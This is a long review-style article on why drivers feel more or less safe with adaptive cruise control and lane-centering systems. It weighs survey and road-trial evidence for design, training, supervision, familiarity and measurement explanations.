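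People may feel safest with the levels they already know, so the level that feels safest may change over time. Rödel and colleagues found in 2014 that people most readily accepted the levels already on sale. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety notes that most newer vehicles now have both ACC and lane centering, and Level 2 has gained support as the safest level. The two surveys asked different questions, so comparing them cannot prove this explanation, but the foundation's own trend comes from repeating one question each year.

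The foundation also surveyed 316 drivers in 2019 or 2020 and again in 2024 or 2025. The number who said they would be most comfortable owning a Level 2 car rose from 76 to 100, while the number who chose Level 4 fell from 58 to 39. The foundation warns that these drivers do not necessarily represent the country, and the question was about comfort rather than safety.

Some answers would move toward the middle even if nobody had really changed their mind, because a driver who first chose Level 0 can only move up and one who chose Level 5 can only move down. This cannot easily explain why Level 2 gained drivers while Level 3, also in the middle, fell from 70 to 65. But only 131 of the 316 drivers (41 percent) chose the same level both times. Many evidently have weak preferences among the levels, which a small change in a question or a recent news story could probably shift.

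People who have used a system also judge its safety differently from people who have only read about it. Nordhoff and colleagues cite a European project, L3Pilot, in which more than 80 percent of the people who tried Level 3 functions said they felt safe with the system on, and more than 60 percent felt safe when they had to take over. In the survey by Hewitt and colleagues, people who only read about a Level 3 car rated it as less safe than a Level 2 car.

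These surveys do not establish that using a system makes people feel safer, because people who expect to feel unsafe are less likely to volunteer for a trial or buy the feature. MdynamiX found that drivers who felt very familiar with lane keeping gave it 3.49 for satisfaction, compared with 1.80 from drivers who did not. The first group may have come to like it through use, or the second group may have disliked it at once and switched it off before they could get used to it. The survey by Brell and colleagues has the same problem, because people who see little risk in new technology may be more likely to try it.

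Surveys of current users are the most prone to selection bias. Nordhoff and colleagues distributed their questionnaire to drivers at Tesla charging stations, members of Tesla owners' clubs, Toyota employees and car-related groups on social media. Teslas made up 35 percent of the cars and Toyotas 25 percent. Tesla club members probably like their cars more than other owners do, and Toyota employees had a reason to speak well of the company's products. People who had tried partial automation and given it up had less reason to answer.

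Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2025), in *Disuse of advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS)*, interviewed drivers of Level 2 cars about why they switch features off in some situations or avoid them altogether. The reasons included the drivers' sense of control, knowledge and trust. In the European survey, drivers who switched off ACC also named loss of control more often than poor reliability (22.5 versus 18.4 percent).

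Drivers who like the features in their own cars do not necessarily trust higher levels of automation. In the European survey, Danish drivers were the most satisfied with both ACC and lane keeping, but only 33.9 percent of them had confidence in autonomous driving, compared with 50.8 percent of Germans. If felt safety depended mainly on a general attitude to automation, the Danes should have been among the most confident. They apparently judged the cars they drove separately from autonomous cars.

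### How one driver can give opposite answers

Drivers asked how often a feature has felt unsafe report incidents with that one feature, while drivers asked which level would feel safest have to compare whole cars and choose a level, even if they think every level is dangerous.

A driver might commute 40 minutes each way on a motorway in a car with ACC and lane centering. On every trip, the car drifts toward the exit lane at one exit where the road markings split, and the driver corrects it. This takes about ten seconds. For the rest of the journey, the car stays in its lane and keeps its distance, and the driver arrives less tired than before.

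Le Page and colleagues would ask how often lane keeping compromises this driver's safety. Taken literally, the driver's answer would be "every time I use the feature", the worst score on their scale. Nordhoff and colleagues would ask whether the driver feels safe most of the time. The driver would say yes, because nearly 40 minutes of the trip go well. The foundation would ask which level would feel safest. The driver would choose Level 2, because they remember almost hitting the car in front while tired one evening in an older car, and they do not want to give up watching the road.

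The driver can give all three answers honestly without changing their mind. The same person might also say that conventional cruise control has "never" compromised their safety, perhaps because they only used it on empty roads. Their answers would add to the gap between cruise control and lane keeping in the 2020 survey, and to the support for Level 2 in the foundation's survey. A poll in which drivers choose Level 2 as the safest level therefore does not refute the 2020 result.

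Real answers from a single sample show the same effect of wording. In the survey by Nordhoff and colleagues, the share of Level 2 users who agreed or strongly agreed varied widely across these statements about their partially automated cars.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I feel safe most of the time | 87% |
| I feel anxious most of the time | 8% |
| I am concerned about my general safety most of the time | 21% |
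| I feel hesitant about activating the partly automated mode from time to time | 27% |
| I am unwilling to hand over control from time to time | 41% |

Only 8 percent of these drivers, most of whom were probably enthusiasts, felt anxious most of the time. The share who reported occasional reluctance was three to five times higher. The statements differ in more than frequency, since a driver may keep control for pleasure or because of heavy rain. Still, the first two rows alone would suggest that users were contented, while the last two alone would suggest that many had doubts.

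The 2020 question falls between these two kinds. It asked about unsafe moments, which brings out doubts, but the percentages that Le Page and colleagues emphasized count only people who had such moments most times or every time they used the feature. By that standard, 30.4 percent for ACC is high, and none of the other owner surveys suggests that so many people are so regularly uneasy. Either those surveys missed a common experience because they asked about trust and satisfaction, or some 2020 respondents chose a stronger answer than they meant. Asking one group of owners all three kinds of question about the same car, including conventional cruise control, would show which explanation is right.

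## The explanations on offer and what each predicts

Le Page and colleagues named two possible causes of drivers' unease, system design and driver training. Research on automation in factories and aircraft suggests a third, that supervising a machine is uncomfortable in itself. A fourth possibility is that drivers know cruise control better, and that people who own the newer features differ from those who don't. All four could be true at once, but they predict different things.

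Suppose a car doing 110 km/h on a motorway comes up behind a truck doing 90, so the gap shrinks by about 5.6 meters every second. To use invented distances, the driver would normally brake 80 meters from the truck, and does so with conventional cruise control, but the car's ACC brakes at 60. A driver who waits for ACC to brake cannot tell, for about 3.6 seconds, whether the system is about to brake or has failed to detect the truck.

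### Design

The design explanation is that this ACC brakes too late and gives the driver no sign that it has detected the truck. Engineers could make it brake earlier or display an icon as soon as it detects a vehicle.

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman argued in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) that people wrongly blamed automation itself for accidents in aircraft and industry, when the real fault was design that gave poor feedback to the people in charge. In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated until it reached its limit, and the aircraft then rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman thought a first officer flying by hand would probably have remarked on having to correct more and more. The autopilot moved the control wheels, so the crew could in principle have noticed, but nothing drew their attention to it.

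Norman argued that such automation has an intermediate level of intelligence. It can take over the work in normal conditions but cannot handle every abnormal one or keep people informed as a colleague would. He wanted designers to make it either less capable or more capable. He was writing about aircraft, but his description fits ACC and Level 2 systems well. He also warned against simply adding alarms, and admitted that nobody yet knew how to give continuous feedback in a natural way.

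False alarms are a separate design problem. According to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), they are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers overlook how rare the real hazard is. Suppose, in an invented example, that one situation in 100,000 is a real hazard, and that a system brakes for 99 percent of real hazards and 0.1 percent of harmless situations. The car would then brake needlessly about 100 times for every hazard it caught. Engineers could make the system less sensitive, but it would then miss more real hazards.

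Trust depends on predictability as well as accuracy. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed experiments on trust in machines and found that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one. A system's worst behavior also tended to determine how much people trusted it. Drivers should therefore get used to an ACC that always brakes at 60 meters, but not to one that brakes at 75 meters one day and 45 the next, even though the average is the same.

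Drivers' own accounts fit the design explanation. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, analyzed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, a Level 2 system. Among the passages about safety, they found 37 in which a user felt unsafe, and in all 37 the car had not accelerated, braked or steered as the user wanted. This does not prove that design is the cause, because a driver with a poor idea of what the car can do will also want things that it does not do.

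### Training

Under the training explanation, the ACC in the example works properly and the driver doesn't know that it waits until 60 meters. A driver who knew this would not be alarmed, and would also know when not to wait, such as when the vehicle ahead swerves around a stopped car that ACC is unlikely to react to in time.

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) describe accounts in which trust in automation starts with an accurate mental model of it. On these accounts, not understanding the system can directly make drivers uneasy, because a car they cannot predict will keep surprising them.

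The fullest argument for teaching comes from aviation. Casner and Hutchins (2019), in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?*, describe how the US aviation regulator required ground-proximity warnings in 1974 and warnings about nearby aircraft in 1993. Advanced autopilots arrived in 1983 and had reached about half the airline fleet by 1996. The crash rate did not drop immediately after any of these changes, and pilots began to have new kinds of accident because they misunderstood the automation. Airlines first expanded their manuals, which grew from 342 pages for a Boeing 727 in 1970 to roughly 2,700 for a current Airbus A320, more than pilots could be expected to remember. According to Casner and Hutchins, crashes became rare only after airlines began teaching pilots how the automation worked, how their own attention drifted while using it, and how it had changed the job of flying.

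They want drivers to learn the same three things. They point out that ACC may depend on a single radar sensor in the grille, which driving through a muddy puddle can disable. They also say no designer can build a device that protects people from their own mistaken beliefs.

The aviation history is suggestive, but it rests on two things happening at about the same time. Casner and Hutchins also acknowledge that drivers are less well selected and trained than pilots. Airlines choose their pilots carefully and have them learn alongside more experienced colleagues, while most drivers get nothing similar after their test. The history also concerns crashes, not how safe anyone felt.

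Some of the training could also make drivers more uneasy. For example, Casner and Hutchins want every driver to know that a feature may fail in situations unknown even to its engineers.

### The supervising role

Suppose the ACC always brakes at 60 meters and the driver knows it. The driver must still watch the truck each time, in case the car does not brake.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Engineers automate a process because the machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is working properly. But the machine may weigh more information, and faster, than the person can follow, so the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this monitoring an "impossible task".

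People are also bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Casner and Hutchins put the limit at 15 to 20 minutes. The skills needed to take over also get worse without practice, and the person may need them just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge called the job of monitoring "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. They worked with the system every day, so unfamiliarity probably doesn't explain their behavior, though the automation may have been poor.

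Part of the discomfort may come from a loss of perceived control, a person's sense that they can bring about the outcome they want. Bainbridge reported a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues in which operators had less stress when the process was highly controllable, whether by hand or through adequate automation. They had more stress when the process was fast or when they frequently needed actions they could not carry out directly. Drivers using conventional cruise control still make every response to traffic themselves, whereas adaptive cruise control responds first and the driver has to decide whether to overrule it.

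Drivers may feel safe even when the car doesn't do what they want, if they can easily overrule it. Suryana and colleagues found 54 passages that described feeling safe, and in 13 of these the car had not done what the user wanted. One user always kept a foot near the accelerator to override sudden braking, and felt very safe as a result.

Drivers' self-confidence also matters. Lee and See report that people tend to prefer manual control when they are confident in their own ability and have little trust in the system. A confident driver and a nervous one might therefore react differently to the same 3.6 seconds.

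The main difficulty with this explanation is that supervising can also make people feel too safe. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) summarized a paper he wrote with Casner and Hutchins, in which they warned that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security. According to Lee and See, this can happen because people check a trusted system less often, so they miss some of its faults and their trust continues to grow.

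The theory predicts that drivers who keep watching the road will feel uneasy and those who stop will feel comfortable, so a survey average could not disprove it. To test it, researchers would have to measure attention as well as feelings. If the theory is right, then among people driving the same car, those who watch the road most closely should feel least at ease. Drivers should also feel safer in a comparable Level 3 car, which they do not have to supervise.

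### Familiarity and measurement

Cruise control is older and simpler than the other three features. Le Page and colleagues said respondents were more likely to know whether their car had it because it is older. Drivers who have used it for many years have also had much longer to get used to its failings. The motorway scene may worry a driver in the first month but be routine by the sixth.

Lee and See report that trust takes time to adjust to a machine's behavior, and that researchers could describe the change with a first-order differential equation. In its simplest form, trust after a time t is

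T(t) = T* − (T* − T₀) × e^(−t/τ)

where T₀ is the driver's trust at the start, T* is the level that the system's behavior will eventually earn, and τ is a time constant. If τ were four weeks, trust would cover 63 percent of the distance from T₀ to T* in four weeks and 95 percent in twelve.

If drivers trust adaptive cruise control (ACC) less than ordinary cruise control because it is unfamiliar, the gap should shrink toward zero as they gain experience. If the cause is ACC's design, trust in ACC should settle at a lower level, and the gap should level off without closing. Two owners in their first month could give identical answers for these different reasons, so a survey has to record how long people have had the feature.

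The time-series model explained 60 to 86 percent of the variation in how much people relied on automation, but those people were operating a simulated plant, not driving. As Lee and See point out, people usually have to rely on a system before their trust in it can grow, so a driver who switches off ACC after one bad moment may never discover that it usually works.

If the familiarity explanation is right, drivers really do feel less safe with the newer features, at least for a while. Under the more skeptical measurement explanation, some or all of the gap comes from respondents' mistakes about their cars or from differences between owners.

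Owners of cars with driver assistance may differ from other drivers in ways that bias their opinions of it. In *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman and Donmez surveyed 102 North American drivers who owned a car with adaptive cruise control or lane keeping assistance and 262 who had never used either. Of the owners, 45 percent had an income above $75,000 and about a third had a graduate or professional degree, compared with 28 percent and 18 percent of the others. The sample does not represent all drivers, and the figures do not show the direction of any bias. Wealthier owners might expect more of an expensive car and complain more readily, or they might be keen on technology and forgive its faults.

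### What should be observed

For each explanation, the table shows what should happen to the gap between ACC and conventional cruise control if that explanation alone were true. Familiarity and measurement have separate rows because their predictions differ.

| Cause of the gap | Across makes of car | After instruction | After months of use | When the same people rate both features and researchers check the cars |
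|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Varies widely | Mostly stays | Levels off but stays | Stays |
| Training | Varies a little | Closes | Closes partly, if drivers learn the right lessons | Stays among untaught drivers |
| Supervising role | Varies little | Stays | Stays, or gives way to overconfidence | Stays |
| Familiarity | Varies little | Changes little | Closes | Stays among new owners |
| Measurement | Varies only if owners differ | Does not change | Does not change | Disappears |

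None of these signs is conclusive alone. A gap that varies by make suggests a design problem, but it could also arise because some makers' dealers explain the car better. A gap that closes with use could mean drivers have got used to the feature or have taught themselves how it works. It could also mean the unhappiest owners have stopped using it and dropped out of the figures, so researchers would need to follow the same people over time.

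The supervising role is the hardest explanation to support, because the evidence for it is mostly the gap that remains after better systems, teaching and practice have all been tried. A study that tests only one of these remedies and finds no effect rules out very little, so it is weak evidence that the supervising role is the cause. Road trials and comparisons between makes, experiments that change how a system drives or what it shows, and studies of teaching each test a different part of the table.

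### Why "design or training" is not a clean choice

DeGuzman and Donmez measured drivers' knowledge with questionnaires that had 51 items on ACC and 38 on lane keeping assistance, based on owner's manuals and earlier surveys. They consider it impractical to expect drivers to learn and remember every limitation, and suggest teaching them that the systems are fallible and what the driver's role is.

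Much of what drivers would have to learn depends on engineers' design decisions. Casner and Hutchins describe ACC that a driver can switch on only above one speed and that switches itself off below another. In slowing traffic, a driver who does not know this may suddenly find that the car is no longer braking. The manufacturer could explain the rule better, or it could build ACC that works down to a standstill, so that drivers would not need to learn the rule. A driver alarmed by the first version lacks training, but needs it only because of the design. Norman made the same point about industry, where he thought retraining was too often "a sign of poor overall design".

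Better design does not always reduce the need for training. Bainbridge thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely practice taking over. A driver who has to take over from ACC once a year is less prepared to do so than one who takes over every day.

A two-by-two example with invented numbers shows why design and training are hard to separate as causes. Each number is the percentage of ACC owners who feel that the system compromises their safety most or all of the time they use it. The assumed figure for conventional cruise control is 16%. The improved ACC brakes earlier and shows an icon when it detects a vehicle.

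| | Untaught driver | Taught driver | Reduction from teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ACC | 32 | 24 | 8 |
| Improved ACC | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| **Reduction from improving the system** | 12 | 6 | |

Teaching and better design both help, but teaching helps less when the system is already good. It helps by 8 points with the weaker design and by 2 points with the better one, an interaction of 6 points. The two changes interact because they remove the same uncertainty. A driver who can see that the car has detected the truck has less need to know when it will brake.

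Untaught drivers of the plain ACC are 16 points above cruise control, and the two remedies together remove 14 of those points. How many of the 14 are due to a lack of training depends on which remedy comes first. Teaching removes 8 points if it comes before the manufacturer improves the system, but only 2 if it comes after. On their own, the improved system removes 12 points and teaching removes 8, which add up to more than the whole gap, so the blame can't be divided into percentages without specifying the order. The remaining 2 points might be due to the supervising role, unfamiliarity or measurement.

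The interaction can also go the other way. Suppose the new icon is so obscure that only taught drivers understand it. The figure might be 32 for untaught drivers of the plain system, 30 with either remedy alone and 18 with both. A study of either remedy alone would find almost no effect, and researchers might wrongly conclude that neither mattered and that supervising was just unpleasant. They would need to test all four groups to see that the remedies work together.

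The averages in the 2020 survey combined all four groups. A teaching experiment that uses only one car covers one row of the table, and a comparison between makes among ordinary, mostly untaught owners covers one column. Teaching might therefore have a large effect in one car and a small one in another, and both results could be correct.

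## Road trials and comparisons between makes of car

If poor design makes drivers uneasy, the same feature should feel worse in some cars than in others. To look into this, researchers have put people in production cars and asked how they felt. These trials avoid two weaknesses of the 2020 survey, because the researchers knew what each car could do and the drivers had not bought it. None included conventional cruise control, so they cannot measure the gap that Le Page and colleagues found. But they can show how much drivers' feelings about ACC and lane centering depend on the car, and whether people become more at ease after a few hours or weeks.

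### The same feature in four cars

Kidd, Cicchino and colleagues (2017), in *Driver trust in five driver assistance technologies following real-world use*, studied 54 IIHS employees who drove a Toyota Prius, Honda Civic, Infiniti QX60 or Audi Q7 for up to several weeks. The employees covered 33,584 miles in four months, about 620 miles each. They then rated their agreement with five statements about trusting each feature, and Kidd and colleagues averaged the ratings into a score from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

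| Feature | Average trust | Differences between cars |
|---|---|---|
| Side-view assist (blind spot warning) | 0.98 | Honda 1.23, Audi 1.17, Infiniti 0.58 |
| Forward collision warning | 0.71 | None significant |
| ACC | 0.67 | Infiniti 0.93, Toyota 0.75, Audi 0.72, Honda 0.30 |
| Lane departure warning | 0.53 | None significant |
| Active lane keeping | 0.20 | None significant |

All five averages are above zero, so on average the employees trusted every feature at least a little. Converted to a scale from 1 to 5, their scores for ACC and lane keeping would be 3.67 and 3.20. Drivers in the MdynamiX survey gave 3.76 and 2.80, so both groups trusted ACC more than lane keeping, and their scores for ACC were close.

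Average trust in ACC and in active lane keeping differed by 0.47 of a point, while trust in the most and least trusted ACC differed by 0.63. Trust therefore varied at least as much between different cars' ACC as between ACC and lane keeping. The Honda's ACC scored barely higher than the average for lane keeping.

Some of the 0.63 difference is probably due to chance, because the highest and lowest of four average ratings would differ somewhat even if the systems were equally good. Assuming that 13 people rated each car and that their scores had a standard deviation of 0.7, that difference would be about 0.4. The difference between the Infiniti and the Honda was statistically significant, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it, but the true spread is probably smaller than the table shows.

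The Honda's drivers gave its side-view assist the highest score of any car and its ACC the lowest, while the Infiniti's drivers did the opposite. A driver's general attitude to technology, or to the brand, would have moved both scores in the same direction, so the Honda's drivers were not simply harder to please. Dealers cannot explain the pattern either, since the employees borrowed the cars. More than 80 percent of the complaints about the Honda's ACC concerned how it worked or performed.

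Active lane keeping shows no such spread. Every version may have been about equally mediocre, or there may have been too few cars to show a difference. In a later study with nearly the same fleet, only the Audis and the Honda had the feature, so the comparison may have involved only two cars.

The results for forward collision warning are hard to explain if needless alarms destroy trust. The Honda's drivers noted at least one warning in 70 percent of their daily reports and the Toyota's drivers in 10 percent, yet trust in the warnings did not differ significantly. Perhaps many of the Honda's warnings were justified, or its drivers did not mind them because a warning does not change the car's speed or steering.

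A mixture of good and bad versions of ACC could produce a modest average gap like the one in the 2020 survey. Suppose these drivers would have given conventional cruise control a trust score of 0.80. Compared with cruise control, the Infiniti's drivers would then have trusted ACC more, and the Honda's drivers would have trusted it half a point less. In a survey that did not record makes, ACC would score slightly worse than cruise control, and the gap would appear to come from ACC in general.

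People who work for a road safety institute probably know more than most drivers about what these features cannot do. This knowledge may make them harsher judges or less easily startled, but it also makes lack of training a less likely reason for the differences between cars.

### What drivers liked in a system

Using the same models and an Audi A4, Kidd and Reagan asked 51 of the institute's employees whether the technology improved the experience of driving. According to Automotive Fleet's *Drivers Skeptical of Adaptive Cruise Control, Lane Keeping Systems* (2018), the loans lasted from one day to three weeks and the drivers kept the features on throughout. Overall, drivers agreed more strongly that ACC improved the experience than that lane keeping did. This was also true in the Audis, but the Honda's drivers preferred lane keeping to ACC.

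The preference for ACC found in many surveys therefore depends on the car, and can reverse when the car has a weak ACC or a good lane keeping system. The two studies drew on the same workplace and almost the same cars, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

Drivers who felt the technology made gentle, smooth changes were more likely to say it improved the experience. They also preferred ACC that consistently detected moving vehicles and lane keeping that corrected the steering infrequently. These are drivers' impressions, and nobody measured the systems with instruments. Someone who likes a car may well describe everything it does as smooth, so liking the car might partly explain the reports of smoothness.

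Drivers felt most comfortable using the features on interstates. They were least comfortable using ACC on local roads and lane keeping on curvy roads.

### Lane centering on hills and curves

In *Driver acceptance of partial automation after a brief exposure* (Reagan, Cicchino and Kidd, 2020), volunteers drove five cars that could control both speed and steering. They trusted adaptive cruise control significantly more than lane centering in four of the five. One car improved the driving experience significantly more than the other four.

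Automotive World's *Lane centering problems may limit drivers acceptance of automated systems*, which prints the institute's announcement, lists the cars as a Mercedes E300, an Infiniti QX50, a Volvo S90, a BMW 530i and a Tesla Model S. Twenty employees volunteered and drove each car only once, on either an urban or a rural route in Virginia. More than three-quarters agreed that the systems accelerated and slowed smoothly and detected moving vehicles. Fewer than half agreed that the systems consistently detected lane markings, or that it was clear to them whether the car had detected the markings.

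That last answer supports Norman's complaint about poor feedback. A driver who cannot tell whether the car has detected the lane has to treat every curve as a place where the system might fail. The drivers' opinions of the lane centering also affected their overall rating of a car more than their opinions of its ACC did.

The uncomfortable moments drivers recorded mostly involved lane centering on hills and at intersections. One driver thought that the BMW steered too far over the center line in a right-hand curve and that the Tesla came too close to the guardrail in similar curves. Another objected to corrections that seemed unnecessary and "felt kind of insulted by the car". In Automotive World, Kidd said of the earlier study that drivers want features that fit their driving style and leave them feeling in control.

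Objective tests by IIHS (2018) confirm that ACC and active lane keeping behaved differently from car to car in ordinary situations such as approaching a stopped vehicle or driving over a hill. According to Automotive Fleet's account of the tests, on hills a Tesla Model S stayed in its lane in 5 of 18 trials and a Volvo S90 in 9 of 16, while another car failed all 14 of its trials. The Tesla swerved left and right at the top of a hill until it found the right position, which jolted the testers.

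The employees drove the Model S and the S90, among other models, so their discomfort on hills had a real cause. The tests also show that brand is a poor guide to how a system behaves. Tesla makes both the Model S and the Model 3, but the Model 3 did well on the same kinds of road.

On longer drives, AAA's *Active Driving Assistance* (2020) recorded 521 notable events across several Level 2 cars, about one every eight miles, and 73 percent involved lane keeping. At that rate, a 40-minute commute at 65 mph would contain about five events. General Motors' Super Cruise had significantly fewer lane keeping events than the other systems, but its test drivers worried that it sometimes switched off suddenly with little or no warning.

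These counts make the answers to the 2020 survey more believable. Not every event compromises safety, but if a car does something odd every eight miles, some owners could reasonably say it happens most times they use the feature.

The IIHS test drives also show how hard it is to separate design from training. The routes deliberately included off-ramps, intersections and other places where the manufacturers warn that the systems may not work. Problems were about twice as common on state highways and secondary roads as on interstates. A driver who knew the manual would have switched lane centering off in many of those places, so training might have prevented much of the discomfort. But the manuals are long, and in some of them "highways" means divided roads with limited access. Reagan preferred a design change that would let people use the automation only where it is meant to work.

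### How feelings change with use

If drivers are uneasy because the features are new to them, their unease should fade with practice. *Changes in Trust after Driving Level 2 Automated Cars* (Walker, Boelhouwer and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which 106 employees of the Dutch infrastructure ministry, none of whom had been in a Level 2 car before, drove Tesla, Mercedes or Volvo cars for about 20 minutes. They rated how far they trusted such a car to handle 12 situations without their taking over, on a scale from 1 to 5, before the drive, immediately after it and two weeks later.

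Trust rose in two situations and fell in five. It rose for following traffic on a motorway (from 4.21 to 4.62) and for a vehicle ahead braking hard. It fell for motorway curves (from 3.63 to 2.81), where most of the drivers had felt the car stray from its lane, and for rain, a deer crossing the road, a lane that ends and driving at night.

Walker and colleagues conclude that the drivers had overestimated the cars and ended up with better calibrated trust. This is convincing for curves, which the drivers had experienced. But none of them met a deer or drove at night, and an expert in the passenger seat explained what the car could do. The lower trust in these situations may reflect what the expert said, or general caution after a surprise in a curve. An average over all 12 situations would have hidden both kinds of change, and surveys that ask one question about a whole feature could miss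 them too.

In *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (Stapel, Gentner and Happee, 2022), 30 people drove a Toyota Corolla on Dutch roads with and without its ACC and continuous steering support. Eighteen of them had used ACC before. Every 40 seconds an experimenter asked the drivers how much they trusted the situation and, when the system was on, the automation. They also pressed a sensor with their thumb whenever they felt at risk.

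The drivers did not report more risk with the automation on than when driving by hand, and their trust in the situation was only about 2 points out of 100 lower. If supervising a car were unpleasant in itself, these differences should have been larger, although the measure of risk was crude. Fifteen of the drivers sometimes forgot to press the sensor, and only eight said they had no difficulty with it.

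Skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, was slightly higher with the automation on. This fits the idea that supervising the automation takes effort that drivers do not mention, but Stapel and colleagues found their physiological signals too unspecific to identify individual risky moments.

Drivers corrected the Corolla's steering 3.1 times a minute, and they kept a foot on or above the pedals for 65.8 percent of the time with ACC. They reported risk in only 2.9 percent of the steering conflicts, apparently because the car's steering is easy to override.

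Stapel and colleagues also recorded how often the car was less than 0.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. On quiet stretches of motorway, automation reduced this from 80.6 to 11.4 times an hour. Drivers reported risk in only 3.2 percent of these moments. ACC had reduced a hazard that drivers hardly noticed, so its main benefit did little to make them feel safer.

Neither previous experience with ACC nor the drive itself significantly affected trust or perceived risk in this trial. Stapel and colleagues suggest that the hour-long drive may have been too short. Some experienced users may also have settled on a low opinion of ACC long before the trial.

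Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, studied thirty people who had never used such systems. The participants received training and then commuted in a Level 2 car for six to eight weeks. Twenty completed all four surveys, which used a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question or statement | Start | End | Trend over time |
|---|---|---|---|
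| How much do you trust the systems? | 3.25 | 3.75 | Significant |
| They reduce the stress of driving | 2.85 | 3.50 | Significant |
| They substantially increase safety | 3.60 | 3.80 | Not significant |
| I am anxious and nervous when they are on | 3.15 | 2.70 | Not significant |
| I am surprised by how often they malfunction or shut off | 3.15 | 2.95 | Not significant |
| I do more things unrelated to driving when they are on | 2.60 | 3.25 | Significant |

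Trust increased with use, as the familiarity explanation predicts, but the drivers' belief that the systems made driving safer barely changed. Anxiety fell almost as much as trust rose. With only 20 drivers, a real decline in anxiety could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Trust was still rising at the last survey, so the data do not show where it would have settled.

At the end, 72.4 percent of the 29 people who answered agreed that the system made traveling safer, but 27.6 percent said it made them anxious and nervous, and 44.8 percent were concerned that it would shut off unexpectedly. These drivers had weeks of practice and, as Strayer and colleagues point out, far more training than ordinary owners receive. It is therefore plausible that a sizable minority of drivers would feel uneasy, as in the 2020 survey, even if they knew their car well.

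Small studies of mental workload have less consistent results. In *Driver behavior and workload in an on-road automated vehicle*, 16 people drove a Tesla Model S, and automation reduced perceived workload for Tesla owners but not for newcomers. A reaction test showed no drop in the attention driving required, even for the owners.

In *Partially automated driving has higher workload than manual driving*, eight people drove three Level 2 cars and found them more demanding than driving by hand. In *Acclimatizing to automation*, nine drivers using Tesla's Autopilot reported a low workload that fell over time, and their heart rates fell. Heart rates also fell in the trial by Stapel and colleagues, who attributed this mainly to time spent driving, so the Tesla result may not be due to automation. Together, the three studies suggest that supervising the automation is tiring at first and becomes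 easier, but they included only 33 drivers in total.

If having to supervise the system makes drivers feel less safe, they should feel safer at Level 3, which doesn't require constant supervision. In *Acceptance and Trust*, Schwindt-Drews, Storms and colleagues (2023) had 30 people try Mercedes' Drive Pilot in slow traffic on a German motorway. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust rose from 4.84 to 6.12 after the drive. Perceived safety rose only from 4.43 to 4.70, which was not statistically significant.

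In interviews, all the drivers said they had felt safe, though ten needed a little time to get used to the system. Nine could not turn their attention away from the road because they believed they had to monitor the car. Since almost a third were still supervising, the trial is weak evidence on whether people feel safer when they do not have to. It also had no Level 2 drive for comparison, and the participants came from a university's pool of volunteers and were mostly keen on technology.

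### Regular users and the systems they chose

Owners have much more experience with these systems than people who borrow a car. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) surveyed about 200 regular users each of General Motors' Super Cruise, Nissan's ProPILOT Assist and Tesla's Autopilot. Although all three are Level 2 systems, 53 percent of Super Cruise users and 42 percent of Autopilot users were comfortable treating their system as self-driving, compared with 12 percent of ProPILOT users.

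This 41-point spread is far too large to be due to chance, but it could come from the systems (Super Cruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel) or from the people who buy them. Mueller and colleagues think that design contributes to users' perceptions and warn that the owner groups also differ. In the trial by Strayer and colleagues, people who expected the automation to be more useful before they drove tended to be less anxious with it afterward (a correlation of −0.49). People who pay for such a system presumably expect it to be useful, so they might feel calmer even if the system were no better than others.

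For regular users, the larger problem may be feeling too safe. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers in another IIHS trial were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Volvo's Level 2 system as at the start. Most of the people Mueller and colleagues surveyed said safeguards such as attention reminders were helpful and made them feel safer, but some found them annoying and tried to get around them.

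Systems also differ in what happens when the driver turns the wheel slightly. With cooperative steering, lane centering stays on and the driver and the car steer together, while other systems switch off. Autobody News' *Cooperative Steering Enhances Driver Safety in Partial Automation* describes an IIHS survey that asked 1,260 owners of Ford, General Motors, Nissan, Infiniti and Tesla vehicles what they would do in various motorway scenes. Owners of cooperative systems were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel in the stressful scenes. They were also 26 percent more likely to say they would steer within the lane when passing a trailer, and 29 percent more likely if the trailer was weaving.

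Many owners were wrong about how their own car responded to steering. Mueller, who led the study, thinks cooperative steering may influence drivers regardless of how they believe the system works. If so, design can encourage good habits without drivers having to understand the system, which favors design over training. The survey asked what drivers would do in imagined situations and compared people who had chosen different makes, so it does not prove the effect.

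Suryana and colleagues analyzed interviews with users of one system, Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" Beta, and counted the passages about each maneuver that made drivers feel safe or unsafe.

| Maneuver | Passages about feeling safe | Passages about feeling unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 11 | 3 |
| Changing lanes | 13 | 5 |
| Braking | 26 | 21 |
| Accelerating | 4 | 8 |

Users of this system found the steering reassuring and worried more about the speed control, the reverse of the pattern for most of the IIHS cars. They complained, for example, that the car did not speed up enough to merge onto a highway. The counts are small, came from a keyword search and can include several passages from one person, but, like the Honda result, they suggest that the ranking of features depends on the system.

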